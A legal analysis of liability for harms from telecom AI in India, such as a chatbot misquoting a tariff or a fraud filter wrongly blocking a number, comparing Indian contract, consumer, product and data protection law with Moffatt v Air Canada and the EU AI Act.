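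Individual claims also work badly when many people each lose a little. If a chatbot misquotes a tariff to 4,000 customers and each overpays by ₹50, the operator gains ₹2 lakh, but no customer has much reason to sue. The government's Central Consumer Protection Authority can investigate such cases, and it can order a company to stop an unfair practice and reimburse customers as a group.

### Whether a chatbot's answer binds the company

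The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. A page on the airline's website said that customers could not claim after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

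The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to distrust one part of the website more than another. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission".

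The decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal did not consider whether a vendor should share the blame. But the reasoning fits a telecom operator well, because customers talk to the chatbot on the operator's app, under the operator's name, and usually cannot tell who built it.

No Indian court or commission appears to have decided the same question by early December 2026, but section 19 of the Indian Contract Act could lead to a similar result. Under that section, someone who agreed to a contract because of a false statement, even an innocent one, can insist on being put in the position they would have been in if the statement had been true. If the man in Pune bought his plan because of the chatbot's answer, he could argue that the operator should cancel the roaming charge.

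The operator would reply that section 19 has an exception for people who could have discovered the truth "with ordinary diligence", and that the correct price was on its website. Air Canada lost with a similar argument. The argument is also unattractive because customers use a chatbot to avoid searching through tariff pages. But if the man already had the plan when he asked about Dubai, section 19 would not apply, and he would have to argue that the wrong answer was a deficiency in service.

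Telecom pricing rules give the operator another argument. Operators have to report their tariffs to TRAI and may not discriminate between customers in the same class, so an operator could reasonably refuse to let one customer keep an AI-invented tariff for a year. The same rules are a much weaker reason to refuse that customer a refund for a trip already taken.

An operator might also claim the immunity that the Information Technology Act gives intermediaries, companies that carry or store other people's information. Khaitan & Co (2025) write that the definition broadly covers telecom companies, but question whether it covers AI models that generate data from users' prompts. The immunity would fit poorly in any case, because a chatbot that explains the operator's own prices is not passing on someone else's information.

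### Product liability and the vendor

Neither customer has a contract with the vendor, so a claim against it would need another legal basis. The Consumer Protection Act lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation from the company that made, sold or serviced it.

Even if both customers proved that the vendor's software was defective, their claims would probably fail because their losses fall outside the definition of harm. The definition covers death, injury, damage to other property and the distress that follows from these, but it excludes "commercial or economic loss". The tailor lost income, and the man in Pune has a large bill.

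It is also doubtful whether the software is a product. The Act defines a product as an article, goods or substance in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state" and does not mention software. In *Tata Consultancy Services v State of Andhra Pradesh* (2004), the Supreme Court held that packaged software on a disk counted as goods for sales tax. A lawyer could try to extend that ruling to fraud detection software on an operator's servers. Extending it to a chatbot on a cloud provider's computers would be harder, because the provider never delivers a copy.

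An operator buys software for a commercial purpose, so it is not a consumer and would have to claim against the vendor under its contract. But the Act also treats people who use goods with the buyer's permission as consumers. That might include someone talking to the operator's chatbot, but probably not someone whose number a fraud filter blocks.

A customer would have a stronger product liability claim if the AI caused physical damage. Suppose an operator lends a customer a home router, and the maker's power-saving model overheats it and starts a fire. The customer could sue the maker directly, because the router is clearly a product, the customer was using it with the operator's permission, and the fire damaged property.

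In Europe, a new EU directive on product liability settles one of these doubts by expressly covering software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it does not compensate purely financial losses either, so it would not have helped the tailor.

She could instead sue the vendor for negligence in a civil court. Courts in common-law countries such as India are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the company at fault. For a claim worth ₹9,000, the lawyer's fees alone would make suing a bad idea.

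### Personal data

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 places most duties on the company that decides why and how to process personal data. The operator normally decides this for call records and customer accounts. It remains responsible for what a vendor does with the data on its behalf, "irrespective of any agreement to the contrary", and may use a vendor only under a valid contract.

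The maximum penalties under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act are much larger than any in TRAI's own rules. They are ₹250 crore for failing to take reasonable security precautions, ₹200 crore for failing to report a data breach, and ₹50 crore for breaking most other duties. If a vendor leaked the call records of ten million customers, the Data Protection Board would pursue the operator first, and the operator could then try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract.

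These duties are not yet in force. Under the timetable that the government published in November 2025, the provisions on the Board took effect immediately, those on consent managers took effect a year later, and the main duties and penalties take effect in May 2027. An operator that signs a three-year AI contract now will therefore be subject to the new duties for most of the contract's term.

The penalties will go to the government, not to customers. The Act also removes section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which currently lets people claim compensation when a company's careless security exposes certain sensitive data, such as biometric or payment details. People can bring this claim against a vendor that handles such data on its own systems. From May 2027, customers will lose one of their few direct claims against vendors, and the possible penalties for operators will rise sharply.

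The new Act may not help the tailor. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate if they are likely to use it in a decision that affects someone, but it exempts processing for the prevention or detection of offences. An operator would argue that a fraud filter falls under this exemption. The exemption does not cover security or responsibility for vendors, so the operator would still be responsible for a leak from the same filter.

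A vendor that uses the data for its own purposes takes on the full set of duties, because it is then deciding why to process the data, and the Board could penalise it directly. An example would be a vendor that trains a new product on one operator's call records and sells it to others. A contract clause that lets a vendor use customer data "to improve its products" could therefore expose the vendor to penalties that it would otherwise avoid.

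### How the EU divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

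The provider must also have a written agreement with companies that supply components for a high-risk system, setting out the information, technical access and help they will give. Most free and open-source components are exempt. In India, a start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model has to negotiate for all of this itself.

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. An operator that retrained an open-weight model could therefore take on a provider's heavier duties, while one that installed a finished product would not. This rule ties accountability to actual control more closely than TRAI's draft, which would hold both operators equally accountable. It also resembles the graded liability that India's national guidelines recommend.

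However, the AI Act would probably impose few of these duties on the systems that Indian operators worry about most. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in "critical digital infrastructure", which covers public telecom networks. But the Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect people or physical infrastructure but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. A model that moves capacity between cells is part of running the network, so it probably isn't a safety component, although a lawyer could argue that lost emergency calls put people in danger.

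A telecom fraud filter does not clearly match any use on the list. For a customer service chatbot, the main duty is to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. TRAI's draft reaches much further within telecoms because it covers even low-risk systems.

The EU AI Act's duties on vendors for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act gives harmed customers no right to compensation, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A European tailor with a blocked number would also have to rely mainly on her contract with the operator and on national law.

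### When the operator is the only practical defendant

In India, the operator is the only practical defendant when a customer's loss is purely financial. Such losses include income lost because a number was wrongly blocked, a bill based on a chatbot's mistake and the cost of a day without service. These are probably the most common harms from telecom AI. The sums are usually too small to justify suing the vendor, especially as the customer may not be able to identify it and the court may not accept the claim.

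A customer's claim against a vendor is more likely to succeed if the vendor dealt with the customer directly. For example, someone who gets an AI assistant with a mobile plan usually accepts the assistant maker's terms, and so has a contract with that company. Vendors also face legal risk when their equipment causes physical damage or when they use personal data for their own purposes.

Liability for a death is harder to assign. If a faulty traffic model stopped an emergency call in Kolkata and the caller died, the family could claim against the operator for deficient service. They could also try a product liability claim against the maker if the model was built into a base station, since the Act covers deaths. But they would have to prove that the call would have saved the caller, and that the model rather than the operator's settings stopped it. The operator would still be easier to claim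 against, because the family could rely on a contract and the operator would have a duty to investigate.

People who are not the operator's customers have the weakest position. If another network wrongly labels a small business's calls as spam, the business has no contract with that network or its vendor on which to base a claim. The draft's harm database might not help either. EconoTimes describes it as covering harm to telecom users but does not say whether users can complain about a network they do not use. TRAI could fix part of this by requiring every operator to accept complaints from anyone whose number its AI has flagged.
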